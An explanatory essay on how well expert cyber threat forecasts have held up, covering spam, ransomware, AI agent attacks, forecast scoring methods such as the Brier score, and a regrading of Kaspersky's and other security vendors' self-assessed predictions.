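# How well expert forecasts of cyber threats have held up, and what that implies for AI security

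## Who forecasts cyber threats, and what they forecast

A cyber threat forecast predicts which kinds of attacks on computers and networks are coming, when, and how much damage they will do. Security companies publish forecasts every winter, governments issue their own, and organisations use both to decide how to spend their security budgets. Some forecasts include a date, so they can be checked later. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum that "two years from now, spam will be solved". According to *Gates*, a CBS News report from the meeting, he expected that email senders would have to prove they were legitimate, perhaps by solving a puzzle that only a human could solve, or by running a computation that was small for one message but impractical for millions. His favourite idea was a deposit that the recipient could keep if the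 message turned out to be junk.

Two years later, the email security firm MX Logic reported that spam had averaged 68% of all email in 2005. Specialists from MX Logic and Sophos told the trade magazine CRN, for its article *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, that the forecast had been far too optimistic. The deposit idea had not been adopted. Maurene Caplan Grey, an independent analyst, said Gates had been right because filters had made spam manageable, which was what she took "solved" to mean. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* still puts spam at 44.99% of the world's email, so Gates was wrong by any count of messages, and would be wrong today. Grey had a case if the measure is how much spam people see in their inboxes, and Gates never said which measure he meant.

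### The attacks

Most forecasts concern a few attack types, including ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. Early ransomware only encrypted files. Many gangs now copy the data first and threaten to publish it, so a victim with good backups can still face a demand.

A device botnet is a network of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, that an attacker has hijacked. The owners seldom notice because the devices keep working. Attackers often use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through.

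A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they get from a supplier, so one break-in can expose all of the supplier's customers. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. Forecasters often predict how many of these flaws attackers will find and use.

In an AI agent attack, an AI system plans and carries out many steps with little or no human direction. The best-documented cases so far involve ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security that appeared in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents running on almost any language model turn it into commands and execute them (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According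 to its later notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), campaigns of this kind had begun by October 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI).

The types overlap. Greig also reports that, according to Microsoft, Chinese state-backed attackers used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. Someone who had predicted more supply-chain attacks and someone who had predicted AI agent attacks could both cite this attack as evidence that they were right.

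### The forecasters

Security vendors, the companies that sell security products, services or research, publish so many predictions that Government Technology compiles a yearly roundup of them. Topics near the top of its list for 2025 included AI agents (first as an opportunity and later as a threat), AI-driven scams, more automated ransomware, and supply-chain attacks.

Greenberg (2025), in *Preparing for Threats to Come*, attributes Google's forecast for 2026 to Google Cloud's security leaders and to dozens of analysts, researchers and incident responders. They start from trends that Google's staff already see. Because the forecasts extend informed judgement about the present into the future, they tend to use verbs like "continue" and "accelerate". For instance, Google expected ransomware, data theft and extortion together to "remain" the most financially disruptive kind of cybercrime.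 A forecast like that can easily be right without telling a security team much it did not know.

Other vendors make more specific forecasts. TrendAI, a security company, published its 2027 forecast in late 2026. Most of the items in the summary by Gibson (2026), in *Security threats to look out for in 2027*, say that something will happen "increasingly", but one predicts that, by the end of 2027, criminal markets will price hacked systems by the access to AI that they offer. *Predictions 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, predicted that five governments would nationalise or restrict critical telecom infrastructure, and that spending on protection against quantum computers would pass 5% of IT security budgets. Vendors have a commercial interest in alarm, though that alone does not make a forecast wrong.

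Government threat assessments draw on material that outsiders cannot see, so readers cannot check the reasoning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Its analysts express judgements and predictions using a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. A reader can therefore look up what "realistic possibility" means as a percentage, which isn't possible with a word like "increasingly".

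In an expert survey, a researcher asks a selected group of specialists the same questions and reports the median answer and the spread. The spread is often more useful than the median because it shows whether the field agrees. The results depend heavily on whom the researcher invites and who replies.

Crowd forecasts combine many people's estimates on one question. In *Betting on Cyber*, Brooks and Rosenzweig (2021) describe two main types of platform that produce them, prediction markets and probability polls. On a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event. If a contract pays one dollar when the event happens, a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. In a probability poll, participants state a percentage and usually explain it, and the platform combines the answers. Good Judgment Open, one of the best-known polls, has asked how many complaints the FBI's internet crime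 centre would report for a given year, and whether the New York Stock Exchange would blame a trading halt on a cyberattack. Cyber questions were rare. When Brooks and Rosenzweig searched the archive of another platform, Metaculus, they found four in six years, one of them a general question about NATO. They knew of no crowd platform devoted to cybersecurity.

Statistical models, which insurers rely on heavily, use a record of past incidents instead of a panel. The modeller starts with the base rate, meaning how often incidents of a given kind have happened in the past, and estimates how large the losses run. The modeller then simulates many possible years to estimate how severe a bad year could be. The model's accuracy depends on the quality of the record, and there is hardly any record for a type of attack that is three months old.

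The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. MX Logic measured spam at 77% of email in 2004 and 68% in 2005. Extending that decline of nine percentage points a year would have led to a forecast that spam would disappear in 2013. But spammers have an income to protect, so they change their methods when a defence starts to work. In the talk where he promised the end of spam, Gates wished that attackers would "just do the same stuff they did last year".

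### Capability, use and harm

Each of these methods can produce three kinds of forecast. A capability forecast predicts what attackers or AI systems will be able to do, whether or not anyone does it. A use forecast predicts whether attackers will adopt a given technique in real attacks. A harm forecast predicts the damage, such as losses, outages or deaths.

Related forecasts can have very different outcomes. Suppose that in January a forecaster makes three claims about hospitals for the coming year. The first is that an AI system will be able to break into a typical hospital network and encrypt the patient records without human guidance. The second is that ransomware gangs will adopt such systems, and the third is that hospitals' losses from ransomware will double.

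Suppose that in a laboratory test in May, an AI system successfully attacks a replica of a hospital network. By autumn, investigators have found three gangs using AI agents this way, while the rest still use stolen passwords, which cost a few dollars and work well enough. Hospitals have spent the year building backups that intruders cannot reach, so most victims restore their records within a day and refuse to pay, and the year's losses fall by a tenth. The capability forecast was right, but the harm forecast was wrong, and the use forecast is arguable because the forecaster never said how many gangs would have to use AI agents for it to count as correct.

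Each step can fail even if the one before it happens. For a capability to be used, attackers must hear of it, get hold of it and judge it more worthwhile than their current methods. For that use to cause harm, defenders must fail to stop it. In the hospital story, we might assign made-up probabilities of 90% that the capability arrives, 40% that gangs adopt it widely if it does, and 25% that losses double if they adopt it widely. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%. Someone who reads about the laboratory's success in May and becomes certain of the first step should raise their estimate for all three only from 9% to 10%.

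Losses could also double for reasons unrelated to AI, such as gangs getting better at persuading help desks to give them passwords. The forecast of harm would then be correct even though its explanation was wrong, so it matters whether a forecaster predicted only the damage or also what would cause it.

Published lists seldom separate forecasts of capability, use and harm. TrendAI expects criminals to hand entire intrusions over to AI systems, which is a use forecast. As support, Gibson reports the ARTEX intrusion, which took under three hours. That is good evidence that the capability exists and that somebody has used it, but little evidence of how many criminals will follow. The same list also includes a harm forecast, that the wider public will feel the physical effects of cyberattacks more often in 2027. The evidence for it is an attack in late 2026 that disrupted connected refrigerators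 across Europe. A reader impressed by the evidence for the use forecast could easily give the harm forecast too much credit.

### Why outcomes are hard to see

Capability forecasts are the easiest to check, at least for anyone with access to the system, because a laboratory can build a test network and try the attack on it. Checking a use forecast requires somebody to notice the attack, recognise the method and tell others. Checking a harm forecast also requires an honest account of the losses.

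Disclosing a cyberattack can bring the victim lawsuits, lost customers and the attention of other attackers, and often no law requires it. In the United States, reporting incidents to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, is currently voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 10 November 2026). Congress passed a law in 2022 to make reporting mandatory for critical infrastructure. The rule that puts the law into practice would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there when Mascellino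 wrote.

When the rule takes effect, the number of reported incidents will probably jump, even if attackers do nothing new. A forecast of "more reported attacks on infrastructure" would then come true because Congress required more reporting.

Private statistics also have gaps. A security company counts only what its products detect on its customers' machines, and it can change its method or stop publishing at any time. If it does either, a forecast tied to its figures can no longer be reliably checked. Even the comparison of spam in 2005 with spam in 2025 is rough, because the two figures come from different firms' filters.

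Forecasters have even less data on new kinds of attack. For ARTEX, Greig cites a count by the security firm Censys of more than 1,600 control consoles exposed to the internet, though the true number of installations is probably much higher because many sit behind firewalls. The news aggregator ThreatRoundup, in *FBI* (2026), relays a count of 8,427 exposed consoles seen between June and late November, and adds that some belong to researchers and hired testers. Neither figure is a count of attacks, and ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no incident count. AI agent attacks are certainly happening, but these figures don't give forecasters a base rate.

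Even when an intrusion is public knowledge, people may disagree about who did it and whether it counts as a cyberattack. Governments classify what they know, and private investigators sign non-disclosure agreements. Brooks and Rosenzweig add that people use "cyberattack" for anything from quiet espionage to the destruction of a power plant. In 2017 Good Judgment Open asked whether China would carry out or sponsor a cyberattack, of a "low or higher level", on networks owned by a US entity between 19 September and 30 November. The question specified a country, a type of target and a closing date, which is more than most vendor predictions do. Four years later it was still unresolved because it was unclear whether such an attack had happened.

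## Making a prediction gradable and scoring it

Resolution criteria are written rules specifying the event, threshold, deadline and source used to decide whether a forecast came true. Few vendor predictions include them, so the grader has to write them afterwards, often knowing what happened. This gives the grader a lot of power over the result. It is safest to find the prediction's original wording and date, then set the criteria, a probability and a baseline for comparison, before looking up what happened and computing a score.

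### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Security forecasters often predict that attacks will grow more sophisticated. In *Cybersecurity Trends to Watch in 2025*, an article for the professional association ISACA, the chief executive of a security firm wrote under the heading "More Sophisticated Ransomware" that the threat "stands to become even greater in the near future". He gave no number, source or probability.

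The title supports a deadline of the end of 2025, but the sentence gives only "the near future". A summary might hide that difference, so it helps to find the original wording. The date the forecast appeared also matters, because the event can happen before then. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023), in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, describe a question about whether Congress would pass a law on reporting cyber incidents. Congress passed the law after they had written the question but before they posted it.

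Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. This prediction fails because even a clairvoyant who had watched every attack of 2025 would need a definition of "sophisticated" to judge it. The guidelines suggest breaking such a claim into several specific ones.

One possible measure is the number of zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, since finding or buying them takes skill or money. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for Google in 2025. Another is dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median rose in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and thinks this probably reflects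 growing sophistication. With these figures, the same prediction can pass or fail:

| Test for 2025 | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploited more zero-days than in 2024 | 90 against 78 | True |
| They exploited at least 25% more than in 2024 | Up 15% | False |
| They exploited more than in 2023 | 90 against 100 | False |
| Financially motivated groups exploited more than in 2024 | 9 against 5 | True |
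| Those groups exploited more than in 2023 | 9 against 10 | False |
| At least half of the zero-days were in business technology | 48%, a record | False |
| Median dwell time was longer than in 2024 | 14 days against 11 | True |

Each of these is a reasonable reading of "more sophisticated", but none fits ransomware very well, because Google's record for 2025 has only two zero-days linked to ransomware, too few to show a trend.

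Suppose the grader settles on this rule: "In 2025, attackers will exploit at least 20% more zero-days than in 2024, according to Google's annual review." The rule should also say which edition of the review counts, because Google revises its counts as old incidents come to light. The 2024 figure was 75 when it first came out, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and 78 a year later. A 2025 count of 90 would be exactly 20% more than 75 but only 15% more than 78, so the prediction would be right by the first figure and wrong by the second. The record year has also changed, from 2021, with 106 zero-days, in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) to 2023, with 100, in the 2026 review.

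A prediction should also state in advance which direction of change would support it. Browsers' share of zero-days fell below 10% in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better browser security. They add that attackers may also have become better at hiding, in which case growing sophistication would lower the count. Speed is similarly ambiguous. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second group. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher. Unless the direction is fixed in advance, both longer stays and faster movement could be counted as evidence of sophistication.

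Sources can also disappear. Brooks and colleagues wrote questions around statistics that Emsisoft, Microsoft and Proofpoint later stopped publishing. Six of the tournament's 43 questions ended without an answer. Metaculus advises question writers to name a fallback source for this reason. Even a source that remains available can lead to the wrong result. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was "no".

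### Getting a probability

If the forecaster gave a percentage, the grader can simply copy it. British intelligence analysts use words instead. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out what they mean, in a scale called the PHIA yardstick after the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
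| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 77% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely". The guidance recommends words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. But replacing numbers with words loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common probability words, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that accuracy consistently fell.

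British assessments also use confidence ratings of high, moderate or low, which describe how sound the basis for a judgement is. These ratings don't change the stated probability, so the grader should still score "likely, with low confidence" as 55% to 75%.

Without a yardstick for converting a forecast's words into a probability, someone has to infer the number. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a method in which analysts read each forecast and estimate the probability its language implies. Ideally, these analysts would not know the outcome. Forecasts often give too little information to infer a number. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could translate only 2,013 of them into numbers.

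A vendor's plain "will" is harder to interpret, because it literally means 100%, which few forecasters would defend. A grader could score the prediction at 80% and again at 95%, report both scores, and see whether the choice changes the conclusion.

### Choosing a baseline

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, reports that 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

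Finley could still tell when a tornado was more likely. One came 28% of the time when he forecast it and less than 1% of the time when he didn't. If he had stated those percentages instead of yes or no, he would have beaten the critic's rule on the scores described below.

It is easy to make the same mistake with questions about dramatic cyberattacks. In the tournament that Brooks and colleagues ran, 30 of the 31 yes/no questions resolved to "no", so it was easy to get most answers right. A forecast deserves credit for beating what a sensible person without special insight would have predicted at the time. For a recurring event, that is usually the base rate. In his review of *Superforecasting*, Howard divides the roughly 5,000 attacks on US companies that the press reported in 2021 by about six million companies, which gives an average company a chance of less than one in a thousand. The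 true rate is surely higher because many victims keep quiet, but the estimate is still a more useful starting point than the "high, medium and low" ratings that Howard says he used to give.

For a figure that changes slowly, the obvious baseline is its recent range. In Google's latest figures, the yearly count of exploited zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 for the past five years. Predicting that it will stay in that range is reasonable but doesn't show much skill.

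### Computing the score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check which version each one uses.

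Suppose a vendor makes ten predictions at 80% and six come true. Each correct prediction adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each wrong one adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The total is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.8, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.28. Although most of its predictions came true, the vendor did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

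Saying 60% looks easy only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that six of the ten predictions would come true. Brier made the same point about rain, and expected forecasters to estimate the base rate from past weather records. Ten predictions are also a small sample. If each event really had an 80% chance, independently of the others, six or fewer would still happen about 12% of the time.

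The log score is 1 + log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. A 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1. If the vendor says 80%, a hit scores 0.68 and a miss scores −1.32. For the same ten predictions, the averages are:

| Probability given each time | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
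| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 99% | 0.39 | −1.67 |

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst Brier score for a single prediction is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus avoids this problem with its log score by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

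With either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A score that was simply the probability given to the correct outcome would instead reward exaggeration. Metaculus calculates that, on the question of whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster would average 0.80 by saying 5% and only 0.72 by giving the true chance of about 17%. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p.

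A single score combines two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes: of events given 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the power to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain how to separate them:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

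Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall base rate for every event, which in the vendor's case is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Miscalibration is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Discrimination, which is subtracted, is zero because the vendor gave all ten events the same probability, so the vendor's score is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.28. A competitor might give 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen. The competitor's miscalibration is zero and its discrimination is 0.04, so its score is 0.24 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.20.

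Merkle and Hartman warn that the breakdown makes the most sense when all the questions concern the same kind of event. In a mixed list, the base rate of "yes" depends partly on whether someone wrote "losses will rise" or "losses will not rise".

When a forecast gives a range, as the terms in the PHIA yardstick do, the grader can score both ends. Suppose an analyst calls ten events "likely", which means 55% to 75%, and six of them happen. The Brier score is 0.24 at 55% and 0.26 at 75%. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, and lower is better, so the grader cannot tell from this record whether the analyst beat that baseline. Calibration is easier to judge, because 60% of the events happened and that falls within the range for "likely".

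### Common grading faults

Hindsight affects how graders interpret a prediction as well as how they score it. A grader who knows that dwell time rose in 2025 will naturally read "more sophisticated" as "harder to detect". It helps to write the grading criteria before checking the outcome, or to have them written by someone who doesn't know the outcome.

Someone other than the forecaster should judge the outcome, although some vendors grade their own predictions. On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators can resolve a question, not its author. Private bets can need an outside judge too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that "regularly" sell cultured meat. By late 2021, its terms were so unclear that an arbiter had to settle what they meant.

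Graders also count a prediction as a hit when it describes something that was already happening. The ISACA article cited more than 150 ransomware families as evidence that ransomware was already becoming more sophisticated. If that trend continues for another year, the prediction may be true, but it does no better than a baseline that assumes the trend will continue.

Omissions are the easiest fault to miss in a forecast, because events that nobody predicted never appear on the list of predictions. The ISACA article's advice on phishing covered emails and fake websites. In Mandiant's investigations for 2025, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions, while voice phishing, in which attackers talk to their victims, rose to 11% and became the second most common way in. Grading the article line by line would not reveal that it left out voice phishing. To find such gaps, the grader needs a separate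 list of the year's important events, preferably from someone other than the forecaster.

A forecaster could catch everything on that list by predicting everything, so the grader should also count false alarms. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, or 55%, but 72 of his 100 tornado warnings were false alarms.

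## Grading security vendors' annual predictions

Most security vendors say little about their old predictions, but Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opens each yearly list with verdicts on the previous one. Its research team tracks more than 900 groups and operations that it classes as advanced persistent threats (APTs), meaning skilled, patient hackers who often work for governments. Kaspersky graded its 2022 list in *Advanced threat predictions for 2023*, and its 2023 and 2024 lists in the next two editions. The latest verdicts are in *Advanced threat predictions for 2026* (Kucherin, 2026).

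| List for | Items | True | Partly true | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% |
| 2023 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% |
| 2024 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2025 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| All four | 33 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 64% |

The rise from 38% to 88% probably reflects easier predictions more than better forecasting. For 2023, Kaspersky predicted a new global epidemic like WannaCry (ransomware that spread by itself), more interference with satellites, and hackers using drones to get close to their targets' networks. None of these happened. The 2025 list mostly extended trends that were already visible.

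The WannaCry item shows how much worse a forecast can score when it doesn't state a probability. Kaspersky noted that the largest epidemics come every six or seven years, admitted that the timing was extremely hard to predict, and took "a wild guess" at 2023. One epidemic every six or seven years is a base rate of about 15% a year. If Kaspersky had published that figure, it would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.02 on this item, because no such epidemic occurred in 2023. Graded as a plain "will happen" at 80%, the same item scores 0.64.

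Kaspersky sometimes graded its own predictions generously. It forecast a "record number" of disruptive and destructive attacks for 2023. A year later it reported fewer than in 2022, but marked the prediction partly true because some of the attacks were significant.

Some predictions also recur. Bootkits and rootkits, which hide in the deepest layers of a computer's software, were "hot again" on the lists for both 2022 and 2024, and Kucherin expects more of them in 2026. He also suggests that satellites "may become a new target", although a satellite network was attacked in 2022, which prompted Kaspersky's failed satellite forecast for 2023. A vendor that repeats a prediction often enough will probably be right one year, so a fair record counts every time the prediction was made.

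### The 2025 list under a stricter rule

Kaspersky's best year is a good one to regrade. Suppose an item passes only if the evidence shows that, in 2025, the kind of attacker it named did what its text predicted. If the item predicted a rise, the evidence must also include a comparison with earlier activity. An item is "partly" true if the evidence supports only some of the claim, and "unproven" if the evidence includes no clear example involving the right kind of attacker.

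HarfangLab, another security firm, reviewed the same year in its *2026 Threatscape report* (2026), which provides some of the evidence below. One item concerns drivers, the small programs that let an operating system control hardware. Attackers can install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and exploit that flaw to take deep control of the machine.

| Forecast for 2025 | Evidence | Kaspersky's verdict | Strict verdict |
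|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) form stronger alliances and run more effective campaigns | 120 groups coordinated through hashtags; no comparison with 2024 | True | Partly |
| APT groups attack internet-connected devices more | Botnets and other attackers hit such devices; Kaspersky names no APT group behind them | True | Unproven |
| Investigators discover more supply-chain attacks on open-source projects | A worm infected over 500 software packages; HarfangLab relays a 188% rise in such attacks | True | True |
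| Many more attackers move to the programming languages C++ and Go, which become the most common for malware | One APT group, BlueNoroff, used both; nobody counted languages | True | Partly |
| State-linked groups use AI more widely | BlueNoroff used AI to help develop malware; HarfangLab describes a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agent ran much of an attack | True | True |
| APT groups use deepfakes to impersonate key people | Attackers forged military IDs with AI in a campaign against South Korean targets | True | Partly |
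| APT groups tamper with popular open-source AI models | No confirmed case | False | False |
| APT groups exploit flawed drivers more | Unnamed attackers exploited one; the APT group HoneyMyte used a purpose-built malicious driver instead | True | Unproven |

Clear hits fall from seven of eight (88%) to two (25%). Counting each "partly" as half a hit raises the score to 44%. The two unproven predictions may well be true, since APT groups certainly used hijacked routers in 2024, and a lenient reader who accepted both would count four clear hits. Anyone applying the rule today also knows how 2025 turned out, so the reasons in the table deserve more attention than the total.

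The grade for the deepfake prediction depends on whether the grader uses the headline or the text. Kaspersky's headline prediction was only that APT groups would use deepfakes, and a forged ID arguably satisfies that. The text described cloned voices and videos that would fool employees. If an AI-made image is enough, the headline prediction had come true before 2025 began, because Kaspersky reported in the same edition that a suspected member of Lazarus, a North Korean group, had used an AI-altered photo to get a job at the security company KnowBe4.

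The prediction about open-source software was even harder to prove wrong. Its headline predicted an increase in attacks, but the text below it said that attacks might not increase, though discoveries of them "definitely" would.

The list's title sets a deadline for all eight predictions, and five also mention 2025. None includes a numerical threshold or a percentage. The most testable claim is that C++ and Go would become the most common languages for malware, and Kucherin marked that item true without checking it. Kaspersky called only one prediction "most likely", tampering with AI models, and it was the only one that failed. Tampering with AI models is back on the company's list for 2027, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Kaspersky warns of seven supply chain risks for 2027* (2026).

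Kaspersky itself said that five of the eight predictions described something already under way: hacktivist alliances, attacks on devices and open-source projects, the use of AI by state-linked groups, and the abuse of drivers. Both strict hits are among these five. Of the other three, which predicted something newer, two were graded "partly" and one false.

### Other vendors' self-assessments

Forrester gives its own predictions letter grades. In reviewing those for 2016, it said it had made them detailed enough to be easily proved right or wrong. Two of the five met that standard. The US presidential candidates did debate cybersecurity, and healthcare security budgets rose by 8% against a forecast of 6%. But Forrester also gave itself an A for predicting that $100 million cyber insurance policies would prove futile. It cited Verizon's demand for $1 billion off the price of Yahoo after a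 breach, which has nothing to do with how an insurance policy performed. It gave itself a B for predicting that two chief executives would lose their jobs over breaches, citing the resignations of the chair of the Democratic National Committee and the prime minister of Iceland.

The grading scale in Forrester's *Reflections On 2020* has an F for events that didn't happen and a D for predictions that were "too early". The predictions were for 2020, so any that were too early also failed, and the D is a way to avoid giving them an F. Three of the five predictions included numbers (15% growth in anti-surveillance technology, 20% of enterprise customers banning the use of their data for AI, and deepfake losses above $250 million), but Forrester measured none of them. The only A went to the prediction that a local government would seek disaster relief for ransomware damage, but the evidence was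 about state governments helping private companies.

In *A Year in Review* (2025), the security firm LevelBlue marked its deepfake prediction for 2025 correct, citing a video call that tricked an employee into paying out $25 million. Gregory (2024), in *2024 trends*, a review for IBM of that year's common predictions, dates a $25 million fraud of the same description to the beginning of 2024, months before LevelBlue made its forecast. LevelBlue did acknowledge that predicting more ransomware was "a gimme".

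The insurer Resilience graded itself more candidly in *How our 2025 cybersecurity predictions held up*. It had expected insurers to push their customers into better security, and it marked that prediction wrong because competition for customers had kept insurers' requirements loose. It also made a rare forecast that something would not happen, correctly predicting that no hostile state would cause a long nationwide internet outage, though such outages are uncommon enough that this was fairly safe. Resilience said its forecast that deepfakes would fool a Fortune 500 company "sort of happened", citing phone calls to British help desks that may have involved AI. Its data chief pointed out that a large company might never have to disclose a $1 million transfer, so outsiders don't know whether that forecast came true.

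Some predictions can hardly fail. Rapid7's *2025 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025) predicted that greater visibility would act as "a life preserver" for security teams, and supported this with growth figures for Rapid7's own market and the story of a satisfied customer. Another item listed as a prediction was advice that security teams prepare for both predictable and unpredictable regulation.

Fidelis Security (2026) reviewed its themes in mid-2026 and sorted them into "confirmed", "accelerating" and "emerging". It had expected supply-chain attacks to spread from one supplier to many customers. It found that several of the largest attacks had used stolen access tokens instead of a direct break-in at the supplier, but still marked the theme "confirmed" with high confidence. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026) treats the poisoning of AI training data as the largest departure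 from the company's forecast, but only because the problem had become worse than predicted.

WatchGuard, which also grades itself every year, was tougher on its 2019 list, as its blog Secplicity (2019) reported. The vendors' own results were:

| Vendor | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 2016 | A, B, A−, B−, A |
| WatchGuard | 2019 | 4.5 of 8 true |
| Forrester | 2020 | B, A, B, C, D |
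| HarfangLab | 2025 | 4 of 7 true, 2 partly, 1 false |
| Resilience | 2025 | 4 of 6 true, 1 "sort of", 1 false |
| LevelBlue | 2025 | 4 of 5 true, 1 "yes and no" |
| Rapid7 | 2025 | 3 items, no verdicts |
| Fidelis Security | First half of 2026 | 3 of 6 "confirmed", 1 "accelerating", 2 "emerging" |
| Palo Alto Networks | First half of 2026 | 6 items, none marked wrong |

These results can't be used to rank the firms, because each firm chose its own questions and its own standard of proof. The results also leave out vendors that never review their predictions, and those vendors may well have done worse. Gartner, another research firm, held a webinar on 13 May 2026 about which of its past predictions had been accurate, but the public page for *Top Cybersecurity Predictions* (2026) lists no grades.

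### Marketing and private data

Ignacio Sbampato oversaw the prediction articles at the antivirus company ESET when he was its chief business officer. In Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Predictions Are a Window into a Vendor’s Roadmap and Business Priorities*, he argues that such lists are mostly strategy documents. Vendors begin publishing them in October or November because that is when their customers plan budgets. The predictions tend to present the problems a vendor already solves as next year's most important ones, or to prepare buyers for a product the vendor hasn't released yet. One of his examples is a company that sells automated investigation of security alerts. It predicted that automated repair, the obvious next step for its product, would become standard. It also predicted that money would move out of an older category of tools, thereby telling customers where to find the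 budget for its product.

The usual reply is that vendors see attacks nobody else sees. Their software runs on customers' machines, and their staff investigate break-ins that never reach the press. The security firm Cyble (2025), for example, credits its monitoring with spotting unusual cloud activity long before breaches became public. Sbampato partly agrees. In his experience, mature companies base their predictions on better data and more internal debate, while newer ones rely more on predictions to steer the conversation.

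The graded predictions partly support the theory that vendors' forecasts are marketing. Palo Alto Networks links its forecast about AI identities to its purchase of CyberArk and a new identity product, and follows its forecast about browsers with advice to start with a secure browser. Rapid7's "life preserver" is close to an advertisement, and Resilience's failed prediction about insurers was the most flattering to its own industry. Kaspersky fits the theory less well. Predictions about drones and satellites are unlikely to sell antivirus software, and a company interested only in looking good would not have marked nine of its 33 predictions false. Its 2026 list is dated 5 March, which is too late to influence most budgets, though it also let the company see two months of 2026 before making its predictions.

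Errors in predicted size are also suspiciously one-sided. Forrester reviewed its forecast of 15% growth and concluded, without measuring the actual growth, that it had probably been "too conservative". All eight of Kaspersky's predictions for 2025 have attackers doing more or trying something new. A vendor that sells protection has little reason to predict that a threat will shrink, although one IBM researcher did predict a "ransomware recession" for 2024.

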